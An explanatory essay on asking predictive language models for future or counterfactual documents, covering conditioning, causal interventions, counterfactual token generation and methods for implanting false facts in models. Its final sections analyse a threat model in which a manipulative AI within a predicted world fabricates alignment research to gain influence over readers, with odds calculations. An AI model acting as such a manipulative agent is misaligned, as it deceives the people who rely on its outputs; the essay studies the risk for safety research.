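# Asking Predictive Models About Future and Counterfactual Worlds

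## What does it mean to ask a predictor about another time or another world?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it writes a continuation, whether or not anyone has written that document. The Alignment Forum, for example, is a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A user can type the header of a post on that site, date it 2050, and let the model write the rest.

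In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) take this request seriously as a way to speed up research. If a model could show what alignment researchers will most likely have written by 2050, people could use those insights decades early. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth considers asking for a future post of his own. He gives the simple case for it, which is that the predicted researchers should do about as well as the real ones would have, and the model may produce their work faster than real time. Hubinger and colleagues use alignment as their example, but they expect the same methods and difficulties to apply to any equally hard task.

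### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains that one generates a passage by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text, and feeding the longer text back in. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the most probable token is always selected.

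The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers show the model an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a model that has only been pre-trained. Commercial chatbots then go through post-training, in which developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer.

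A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026. If we ask that model for a post from 2050, the horizon is roughly 24 years. Its training data include no text from those years, only text in which earlier writers imagined them.

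What the user types is a condition, and the word has its ordinary meaning from probability theory:

P(text | prompt) = P(prompt followed by text) / P(prompt)

The probability that a predictive model gives a continuation is a share of the documents that begin with the prompt, with each document weighted by how probable the model considers it. The share is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to documents continuing with that particular text. It doesn't depend on what the user wants or whether the prompt is true. If the prompt includes a header dated 2050, the model treats the header as something that occurred and predicts what would tend to follow it. Prompting is the most familiar way to impose a condition, but Hubinger and colleagues count others, including some kinds of further training.

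### Hidden states and the camera

So far this is arithmetic on strings of tokens. Hubinger and colleagues add an account of what a very good predictor would have to do to get the arithmetic right. Its central analogy comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues about a model that predicts what a camera will show. The camera points at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the same scene in front of the lens, the picture stays the same, so even a perfect prediction of the picture doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there.

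A language model also has a "camera", which is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write about some of what happens, part of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. Hidden states are facts about the world that explain why the text is as it is, but that the model never observes directly. One of them is the date of writing. Tokens are ordered by their position in the text, not by date, so the model has to estimate a document's date, much as it estimates its author.

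On this picture a predictor answers in two steps. It infers backwards, from the condition to the states of the world that would probably have produced it, and then forwards, from those states to the text they would produce next. Hubinger and colleagues set this out in words and diagrams. In symbols, with w standing for a possible world, it comes to

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(text | w, prompt) × P(w | prompt)

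where the sum runs over all the worlds that the predictor treats as possible. These worlds exist only in the model's expectations. Nobody is claiming access to parallel universes.

Their example of the backward step is buried treasure. If we know that we will discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday. Causes run forward in time, but a later observation is still evidence about earlier states. Similarly, the header of a post from 2050 is evidence about that year and all the years before it. The predictor can infer, for instance, that the forum survived and that something was still posting there. Whether the poster was a human researcher or an AI system is another hidden state the predictor has to infer.

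The camera also limits what a user can ask for. The user can condition on an observation, such as a document reporting that the diamond is in the vault, but not on the diamond actually being there. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. A user who wants the writings of a world that has solved alignment can only supply text that such a world would probably produce, and hope that other worlds would be much less likely to produce it.

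Hubinger and colleagues argue that a text predictor has to model the world as well as the author. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model of the author alone would predict badly. They do not expect a complete simulation, because extra detail about remote events improves token prediction less and less. The predictor should therefore model the writer's immediate environment in the most detail and distant matters in the least. I think this is a reasonable argument for some world model, but it does not establish how good that model's picture of 2050 would be.

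### Where the proposal comes from

Treating a language model as a source of alternative worlds began as a way to write fiction. Reynolds and McDonell called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a "multiverse generator", and built an interface in which writers could grow a story as a branching tree. They distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that such a tree explores. A passage leaves much about the present unstated, such as whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil, and even a fully specified present can develop in many ways.

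Alignment researchers took up the idea in 2022. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, written in response to a prompt from Evan Hubinger, Jermyn (2022) imagined a model that accepts observations about the world as well as the first lines of a text. In his boldest condition, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. Two thousand years later, researchers produce a textbook, and others spend another century checking it. The model must then continue the text "The contents of the textbook are:".

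Johannes Treutlein and Arun Jose, both mentored by Hubinger, followed in July 2022. Treutlein credited many of his ideas, including the main one, to McDonell and Reynolds. He thought it would be safer to use a model repeatedly for small pieces of research, with prompts close to its training data, than to ask it outright for a textbook from a century ahead. To show how a model might predict the future, Jose imagined asking one for the last public broadcast before an asteroid impact. A strong enough model, he said, would allow for how society had changed by then. Jermyn and Treutlein later wrote the 2023 paper with Hubinger and two others.

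One commenter under Jermyn's post pointed out that the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and asked why a language model should simulate anything. The objection counts against the more literal idea that a model runs a world for two thousand years. It counts less against the claim about inference, because a model can draw conclusions about hidden states without stepping through history year by year.

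### The ARC report

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of the idea on text-davinci-003, a post-trained model of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, at temperature zero. They first gave it only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem" and general remarks about defining goals and developing frameworks. Then they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which produced the diamond-and-camera report. This time the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined its contents.

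Conditioning explains the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 documents with the bare title only discuss the problem and 5 make a real attempt to solve it, and that the ARC header appears on 1 in 1,000 of the discussions and 1 in 20 of the attempts. Attempts then make up about 72% of the documents with the header. The header changes which kind of document the model is continuing, but gives the model no new information about alignment.

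The demonstration is weak evidence, though. It compares only two outputs, which cannot show how reliable the effect is, even though both were first tries and not cherry-picked. The second continuation is an introduction that promises principles and strategies without supplying any. Hubinger and colleagues stress that they had elicited a document *claiming* to solve alignment, with no way to tell whether it was the model's best attempt. Post-training also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci, which at temperature zero mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text. The header names a source, not a date, so the result has no bearing on predicting the future. An earlier draft included an example with a future date, but they removed it after deciding that the effect was not clearly real. Nobody can rerun the test on OpenAI's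 own service, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists both models as shut down on 4 January 2024.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides better evidence that source labels matter. The researchers trained models on documents with each one's web address in front of its text. Starting a prompt with factquizmaster.com, a made-up address, raised these models' accuracy on commonsense questions by as much as 6 percentage points, and starting with wikipedia.org cut toxic output several-fold. But the commonsense questions had known answers, and a label that helps a model recall common knowledge may not help with a problem that no one has solved.

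### A later date or a different present

A user who wants better alignment research than anyone has yet written can ask for work from the real world at a later date, as with the post from 2050. The user can also describe a different present, such as one in which governments paused AI development years ago and alignment research got much further. Hubinger and colleagues call this a counterfactual present, and they remain undecided about which approach is safer or more useful.

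Asking about another time and asking about another world correspond loosely to Reynolds and McDonell's two uncertainties, how the present might unfold and what the present might be. A request can combine both, as with Jermyn's textbook, which needs an altered past and a date two millennia on. The two are still worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways. A prediction about a later date has to account for whatever may happen in the intervening years, including AI systems controlling what people get to read. Changing the present avoids some of that, but the more improbable the described world, the stranger the explanations a predictor may find for it.

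A prompt's wording does not always show whether the user is asking about another time or another world. An undated solution to all of alignment could come from a later year or from an unusual version of this one. Even an explicit "2050" is ambiguous, since anybody writing today can put that date on a document. Johnswentworth raises a separate difficulty with asking about another world. He would like to alter the world so that researchers can work in peace, but he holds that a prompt can only condition on text, which is different from altering the world.

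All of this assumes that the model is a predictor, meaning that it outputs the text it estimates to be most likely and has no other aim. For example, it must not choose an early word to make later ones easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis and list alternatives ranging from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They think the large language models of their time were plausibly predictors in this sense.

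Post-trained assistants only partly fit the description of a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. Pure prediction would give no reason to favor either outcome, but the model completed the message with the harmless one 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near 50%.

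## Does a prompt change the predicted world or only report on it?

A user who wants research from a world with an AI pause might open the prompt with a news item announcing one. A predictor treats the item as evidence about the world that produced it, but the user probably meant the world as it is except for the pause. These two readings of the prompt can lead to very different answers.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

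The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that we learn X, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, overriding whatever would normally determine it. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm.

Computing P(Y | do(X)) requires a causal model, which has an equation for each variable that gives its value from its causes and random noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, define an intervention as replacing one of these equations and leaving the rest unchanged.

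Here is an example with invented numbers. A predictor gives a 10% chance that a serious AI disaster has occurred by a certain date. After a disaster, governments pause AI development with probability 60%. Without one, they do so with probability 2%. A disaster followed by a pause therefore has a probability of 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, and a pause with no disaster has a probability of 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. If we now read that governments have announced a pause,

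P(disaster | pause) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.018) ≈ 77%

If we impose a pause instead, we replace the equation for pauses with "a pause happens". The disaster, if there was one, came earlier, and its equation hasn't changed, so P(disaster | do(pause)) is still 10%. This probability doesn't cover later disasters, which a pause might well prevent.

So if a prompt reports a pause, seven or eight of every ten continuations should come from worlds that have been through a disaster, where researchers may be working under emergency rules or not working at all.

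The question "What if there had been a pause here?" is a counterfactual, which neither number quite answers. Pearl computes counterfactuals in three steps: infer the background from what actually happened, change the fact, and predict what follows. Suppose we know only that no pause has happened. That is mild evidence against a disaster, lowering its probability from 10% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.882), or about 4%. We then impose the pause on the remaining worlds and predict what follows.

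| Question | Chance of an earlier disaster |
|---|---|
| We read that governments announced a pause. What else is true? | 77% |
| Someone imposes a pause, and we know nothing else. | 10% |
| There was no pause. What if there had been one? | 4% |

The last row is closest to what people usually want from a counterfactual present. If we also know that no disaster has happened, the 4% drops to zero.

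The calculation depends on which way the causation runs. If pauses caused disasters, and the two occurred together just as often as before, imposing a pause would raise the chance of a disaster to 77%. We couldn't determine the direction from records of which worlds had pauses and which had disasters. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a similar gap in systems that learn from logs to predict what follows an action. The logs record what happened after past actions, while a planner needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently. A hidden cause behind both the past actions and their outcomes can make the two differ without raising the prediction error.

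A user can narrow the gap by adding observations. If the prompt established for certain that no disaster had occurred, there would be no gap on that point. But the prompt can only include a statement that none occurred. Suppose a tenth of the pauses that follow a disaster come with an official denial, and every pause without a disaster comes with a truthful statement that there was none. Given such a statement, the probability of a disaster falls from 77% to 25%, which is still well above 10%.

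Another option is to condition on a cause of the pause that has nothing to do with disasters. A commenter under johnswentworth's post suggested a run of weather that shifts voter turnout and puts supporters of strict AI regulation in office. Learning about the weather doesn't change the 10%, unless the predictor suspects that an AI engineered it.

### Can a prompt reach a safer world?

johnswentworth wants the predicted world for his researchers to be a peaceful one, where AI is not going to take over, but he argues that prompting can't produce it because a prompt only conditions on the distribution of text the model has learned. A counterfactual needs a different distribution, which requires modifying the model's internals.

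One commenter objected that the training data already describe worlds other than the current real one, because they include fiction, historical texts and mistaken texts. The commenter asked why, if a model can generalize to a post from 2050, it couldn't also generalize to a post by someone who has worked in a stable, research-friendly environment for 30 years.

Johnswentworth replied that people in our world wrote all that fiction. A novelist can imagine what researchers in a safer world would write but doesn't know what they would discover, and those discoveries were the reason for asking the model.

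The commenter then recast the problem as one of how the model interprets the prompt. Given a header dated 2050, a model might predict a story that uses the tropes of fiction, or a genuine post that extrapolates current trends. Enough prompting should get it to extrapolate, and the commenter thought the same approach would work for a research-friendly environment.

Johnswentworth accepted that a model could plausibly learn how forum posts change over time and extend the trend to future dates, since the posts in the training data span a fair range of years. But the data all come from one world, so a model has no examples from which to learn how worlds where AI takes over differ from worlds where it doesn't. He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment. To write that program, though, we would first have to work out how to simulate the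 researchers without the language model.

He is right about fiction and right that reporting a pause is different from imposing one, but he goes too far in concluding that no ordinary prompt reaches a safer world. The training data come from a single world, but the predictor has incomplete information about that world, especially its future. In the example above, it assigns 90% probability to worlds without a disaster, and an observation can raise or lower that probability. If the predictor assigns a decent probability to AI development going well, then a 2050 in which it went well is a possible future of our own world, and the user can reach it by ordinary conditioning, without a counterfactual.

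Much then depends on how certain the predictor is. When another commenter doubted that anyone could be so sure of doom, Johnswentworth answered that our own certainty doesn't matter. He argued that a model that generalizes far enough to be useful here can probably also guess confidently whether AI takes over. If the guess is pessimistic, the prompt has to overcome it, and he expects most of the remaining scenarios to be bizarre.

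His argument is also stronger for the present than for the future. The training data of a model trained through 2026 includes many documents from years without a worldwide pause. A news item dated 2024 that reports a pause conflicts with all of them, so it is much more likely to be a story or hoax written in our world than a report from a different 2024.

### When a model's own words count as evidence

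In the cases so far, the user supplied the misleading observation. A model also supplies some, because it conditions each new token on the ones it has already generated. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can lead a model to draw false conclusions from its own choices.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but it never sees where the prize is before the expert chooses. The model predicts the expert's results perfectly. When the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

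Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this pick as it would treat the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same for box 2. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the two possible locations keep their equal probabilities:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The location of the prize has the same role as the disaster in the earlier example. It causes the expert's choice, so the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is. The model's own choice is not evidence of this, because the prize's location did not cause it.

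Later observations don't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 60% and each of the others with probability 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. On these figures, a model that counts its own pick as evidence gives machine 3 a 33% chance of being the best, up from 20% before it played. A model that treats the pick as an intervention learns only from the loss, and its estimate falls to about 8%.

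The researchers ran each method three times, for twenty rounds per run. Two of the three conditioning runs got stuck mostly on a wrong machine, while all three intervention runs ended mostly on the right one. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that cannot determine who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text, and people who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect such errors to be small when the rest of the context makes the hidden facts clear and large when it is ambiguous.

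The model still samples documents correctly, because drawing one token at a time and conditioning on the earlier ones is the right way to sample a whole document. A record in which the expert opens box 1 and finds a prize is typical of such documents. But somebody who relies on that record to choose a real box can go wrong.

The same applies to a predicted textbook from 2050. If page 10 contains the claim that mathematicians have checked a lemma, the later chapters will build on it, because such claims are usually true in real textbooks. But nobody has checked anything in this case, so even a long, consistent continuation is much weaker evidence for its contents than a real textbook would be.

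Both papers offer remedies. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who knows the hidden facts and shows, at each step, what they would have done. Recordings of experts are not enough, because the expert has to respond to situations the model has created. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates these delusions, and they found that it reduced the delusions in simple games. Neither remedy works for a post from 2050 or from a world with a pause, because no expert from there can correct the model and no results from there are available for retraining.

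### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Johnswentworth suggested modifying the model's internals instead. He knew of techniques that did this for simple facts, but he didn't think they could handle anything as complicated as a world in which AI doesn't take over. Researchers have since worked on several versions of the problem.

The most exact results concern the model's own text. If we change a word and let the model generate the rest again, the result reflects new randomness in the sampling as well as the new word. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) hold this sampling noise fixed. Their sampler adds a random number to the log-probability of each candidate token and picks the highest total. By reusing the same random numbers after changing a word, they carry out Pearl's three steps with the sampling noise as the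 background. In their illustration, a model answers that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple", the answer continues with the color of lavender if the noise is held fixed, but with something else if the noise is fresh.

Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to text whose random numbers nobody saved, by inferring numbers that could have produced it. They combined the method with a direct edit to the weights of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and computed what the edited model would have written with the same random numbers. Of these counterfactuals, 54.6% put the Louvre in Rome and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the founding date went from 1308 to 1108, and a pope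 became the founder.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to spurious associations in the model. But some of these changes would be correct. If the Louvre stood in Rome, someone else would probably have founded it. It is hard to tell the real consequences of the move from things the model merely associates with Rome.

Reusing the same sampling noise can also favor the same token in a new scene even when the token's meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, a lion approaches and option 2 means facing it. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely, even though the earlier choice was cautious. The paper's method carries over the meaning of the choice, such as "cautious", instead of the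 token.

Answering a counterfactual question about the world means holding fixed things like elections, budgets and what individual researchers know. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) holds a much smaller environment fixed. It estimates what would have happened if an operator had given different instructions to an agent that configures a 5G base station. The method infers the network's hidden conditions from what happened, then reruns a simulator under the new instructions. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the network again from scratch. The "real" network in these tests was also a simulation, though a more detailed one.

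Nobody has a simulator for the history of AI policy, so the language model would have to serve as one. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) found in *Counterfactual reasoning* that language models can infer the noise in one example and reuse it in a changed one. They mainly tested linear regression on synthetic data and found only preliminary evidence that the ability extends to stories.

Another approach is to change what the model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false fact: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on about 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. They based the documents on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, because a bare fact leaves too much open. For example, saying only that gravity follows an inverse-cube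 law leaves open whether the year would be a different length.

Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, and the direct edits did poorly throughout. The synthetic documents worked much better, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept the inverse-cube law applied it to physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text containing it.

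That method needs a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained a single model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. This is the closest method so far to a prompt that changes the predicted world. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on a new false fact, without citing the prompt as its source, in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% for the original model. It abandoned the false fact more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact at a time. It also did worse on events dated after its training cutoff, such as a future AI pause, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. The models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters, and Sutradhar and Roger think more capable ones could be harder to convince.

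These methods are still far from able to handle a fact as large as "AI was paused." Moving a museum changes a few sentences in a few documents, but a pause would change laws, company plans, research careers and much of what people write about AI. The model would have to get all of this right for the predicted research to be worth reading. Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering the training data to remove whatever makes a condition implausible, but warn that this fails if the model starts to predict the filtering.

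Even a firmly implanted pause might act as an observation. A model that has read 40,000 articles about a pause can infer an earlier disaster from them, just as it could from a single news item. The main tests in both papers on false facts look at whether a model works out a fact's consequences or holds on to the fact under pressure. To learn whether implanting a fact works as an intervention, researchers would also have to test what the model believes about the fact's causes. In the example above, they would implant the pause and check whether the model's estimate of an earlier disaster stays near 10% or rises towards 77%.

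## What does a predictor infer from an unlikely condition?

A news item about an AI pause makes an earlier disaster more probable because disasters often lead to pauses. Other conditions have no familiar cause. For example, a prompt might consist of press statements, news articles and a research paper, all reporting that researchers solved alignment last year. If nothing in the training data suggests that they were close, every explanation of these documents is unusual, and the predictor has to compare how likely these explanations are. Alignment researchers worry most about the explanation that an AI secretly controls the predicted world and arranged for the documents to exist.

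### The odds calculation

Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, give a simple model of this inference. Some of the worlds the predictor considers contain a manipulative AI, one that shapes events or texts there to influence whoever reads the prediction. Such an AI may not be able to tell whether its world is real or exists only in a predictor's calculations. If the world exists only in the calculations, people outside will read what the AI writes, and it could gain influence over them by producing a thousand years of fake alignment research, using few of its resources. Lucassen and Hubinger also mention reasons from decision theory for an AI to seek influence in worlds where it doesn't exist.

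The predictor can write what such an AI would write even if no such AI exists, as long as it assigns that AI some probability. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is dangerous even if the predictor is no smarter than a person. They compare it to trusting a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. They think hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival.

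Let n be the prior probability that the world contains no manipulative AI, and let c be the probability that the condition comes about in such a world. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a manipulative AI knows which condition the user will choose and makes it come true almost without fail. The condition then arises without a manipulative AI with probability nc, and with one with probability 1 − n. Bayes' rule gives

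P(no manipulative AI | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor starts with a 0.1% probability of a manipulative AI, so n is 0.999. If a condition has a 1% chance of arising without one, nc is 0.00999 and 1 − n is 0.001. Conditioning on it raises the probability of a manipulative AI to 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 9%. Less likely conditions raise it further.

| Chance that the condition arises without a manipulative AI | Probability of a manipulative AI, given the condition |
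|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

The odds of a manipulative AI start at 1 to 999. The condition multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the condition is with a manipulative AI than without one. Here that ratio is 1/c, so a 1% condition multiplies the odds by 100, to roughly 1 to 10.

### Why the risk has a floor

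In this model, no condition can lower the risk below the 0.1% prior, because c is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at least 1. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditions that would slow AI progress, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories. Such a disaster makes it less likely that somebody later builds a dangerous AI, a risk that otherwise grows with the horizon. It doesn't make it less likely that one already exists, since an AI able to fake any observation could also fake news of the disaster.

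The same arithmetic limits how improbable a condition the user can reasonably use. The two explanations are equally likely when c equals (1 − n)/n, which is about 0.1% here. For anything less probable, the predictor is more likely than not to be describing a manipulated world. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on the user's alternatives. Lucassen and Hubinger rule out any condition whose probability is below the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds. The cutoff is about 0.1% if the other plan has even odds, and about 0.01% if its odds are 1 to 9. They advise staying well above the cutoff, because few people can trust their forecasts of such small probabilities.

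Both n and c are the predictor's probabilities, which may be quite different from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a detailed theory of international politics in which a major nuclear war is extremely unlikely. Suppose the user thinks a war has a 5% chance and the model assigns it 0.05%. With the same prior as before, the user expects conditioning on the war to carry a 2% risk of a manipulative AI, but the model's estimate is 67%. The model's prior might also be higher than the user expects, because of uncertainty about what other AI companies have built. With a prior of 5%, a condition with a probability of 1% leads to a risk of 84%.

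Users can reasonably assume that their own world has no manipulative AI, because if it does they have already lost. The predictor's outputs don't have to reflect that assumption, because they are based on its training data, which may not rule out such an AI.

The risk of drawing many samples also depends on whose uncertainty the risk figure describes. If the predictor itself gives a manipulative AI a 9% probability, each sample carries its own 9% risk, and the chance that at least one of ten comes from a manipulated world is about 61%. If the predictor is almost certain one way or the other, and the 9% is only the user's guess, ten samples are hardly riskier than one. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* expects predictors to be much less uncertain than their users, which would make repeated sampling safer. But it also warns that a manipulative AI could keep its presence off the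 internet, which would leave the predictor uncertain and make repeated sampling dangerous.

### How sure is the AI to produce the condition?

A manipulative AI can't make every condition nearly certain. It can't arrange both a nuclear war and an unbroken peace, so it has to know which one the user will ask about. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn wrote that he was struck by how heavily the argument depends on this assumption. If the AI has to guess, the condition could easily be evidence against a manipulative AI.

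Let s be the probability that a manipulative AI would produce the condition. Then

P(manipulative AI | condition) = (1 − n)s / ((1 − n)s + nc)

and the likelihood ratio becomes s/c. Here is the 0.01% condition again, with the same 0.1% prior.

| Chance that the AI produces the condition (s) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50% |
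| 0.01 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

At s = 0.001, the 91% risk falls to about 1%. Once s is smaller than c, the risk drops below the prior, so the floor on the risk also disappears. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the lowest safe probability for a condition falls with s. At s = 0.001, the two explanations are equally likely only when the condition has a probability of about one in a million.

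Jermyn also proposed lowering s on purpose. A user could prepare ten strategies and pick one at random, giving the AI at most a 10% chance of guessing the choice. If any of a thousand weather patterns would push politics in a useful direction, the AI's chance of guessing correctly would be even lower.

Lucassen answered with an example of four mutually exclusive helpful events, each with a 1-in-8 chance of happening. (If they could happen together, the AI could arrange all four.) The user picks one at random and conditions on it. That event has probability 1/8 without a manipulative AI and 1/4 with one, because the AI has a one-in-four chance of guessing which event the user picked. The likelihood ratio is 2. Conditioning on "one of these four events happens" gives the same ratio, since its probability is 1/2 without the AI and 1 with it. Picking at random is therefore no better than making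 the less specific request. Jermyn agreed, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomizing in more complicated cases.

This answers the proposal to randomize, but it doesn't show that s is close to 1. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that every malign superintelligence would care about fooling people who query predictors. If one in ten cared, and those anticipated a particular condition one time in a hundred, s would be 0.001. But some requests are easy to anticipate. Anyone who has read the alignment literature could guess that people will ask for a full solution to the alignment problem, and an AI would only have to produce the documents, not the solution, so s might be fairly high for that request. It could be tiny for a long and idiosyncratic set of conditions. The 91% figure is therefore a worst case. The true risk could be hundreds of times smaller, but the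 argument doesn't establish how much smaller.

### Does improbability matter by itself?

Johnswentworth measures how unlikely an outcome is in bits, the number of times you must halve a probability of 1 to reach the outcome's probability. A 1-in-32 chance is 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32, and a one-in-a-million chance is about 20. If a model concludes that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, he says, humanity needs 5 bits of help from somewhere. He expects that predicted researchers can safely supply only a few bits. He also treats the number of bits as a direct measure of how far a model has to generalize beyond its training data.

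A commenter disagreed with this last step and gave the example of a daily weather record, with rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th, and so on. If each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, any particular 30-day record has a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits. Yet such a record is ordinary and hardly differs from what the model saw in training. An AI with no interest in the weather would leave it alone, so the record is equally improbable with and without a manipulative AI. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record is not evidence either way.

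The commenter contrasted this with finding ten coins on a table, all showing heads. Tossing them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving that result, but nobody would think it happened by chance, because people like to lay out coins that way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone arranged the coins, and that people who arrange coins choose all heads half the time. Seeing ten heads raises the probability that someone arranged them from 1% to 84%. Any particular mix of heads and tails is just as unlikely to come from tossing, but someone arranging the coins would almost never choose it. If people who don't choose all heads pick one of the other patterns at random, seeing a mix lowers the probability of arrangement from 1% to 0.5%.

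Like the jumble, the exact wording of a thousand-word article is extremely improbable whatever the world is like. If improbability alone were evidence of a manipulative AI, a predictor would infer one from every article it read. The odds should change only when a prompt has features that an AI would be more likely to produce than other sources would. A record of the weather has no such feature, unless the weather would decide elections and an AI could foresee that somebody would ask for exactly that.

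### The other explanations

The discussion so far has considered only two kinds of world, but a predictor given reports that alignment has been solved has many more explanations available. The reports may be true because the researchers were lucky, or they may be honest mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a model assigns no probability to a technique working, reports that it worked will raise the probability it assigns to somebody having made a mistake or manipulated people.

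A predictor may also infer that the text is a joke or fiction. As Hubinger and colleagues note, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' post. One can exclude this by adding observations that the textbook is still online on other days, that reliable newspapers cover it, and that researchers sign statements that it is correct. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models take such requests as fiction.

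The predictor may also correctly infer that somebody wrote the documents as a prompt to get a prediction. Training data already contain prompts, so the most likely continuation might then be more of the prompt, or whatever text surrounds a prompt in a database of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide the truth from a capable model, because some things, such as the factors of a large number, are much easier to check than to fake. They would prefer a model that infers it is reading a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the condition were true. They are unsure which of these behaviors training produces.

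The predictor may also recognize its own earlier output. It is then predicting itself, so any continuation it produces correctly predicts what it will say. If the documents contradict each other or the laws of physics, the predictor may instead treat them as part of a fictional work that exists in its world, such as an animated film.

An invented example shows how these explanations compete. For simplicity, the first row covers all genuine reports, whether the researchers were right or wrong. The third column gives the chance that each source would produce the documents in the prompt. The last column gives the probabilities after the user adds newspaper coverage and signed endorsements. In the example, genuine research and a manipulative AI would always come with these, a prompt would include them one time in ten, and a joke or story one time in a thousand.

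| Explanation | Prior | Chance of producing the documents | Posterior | After the endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 32% |
| Joke or fiction | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 0.3% |
| A prompt | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 32% |
| Manipulative AI | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 36% |

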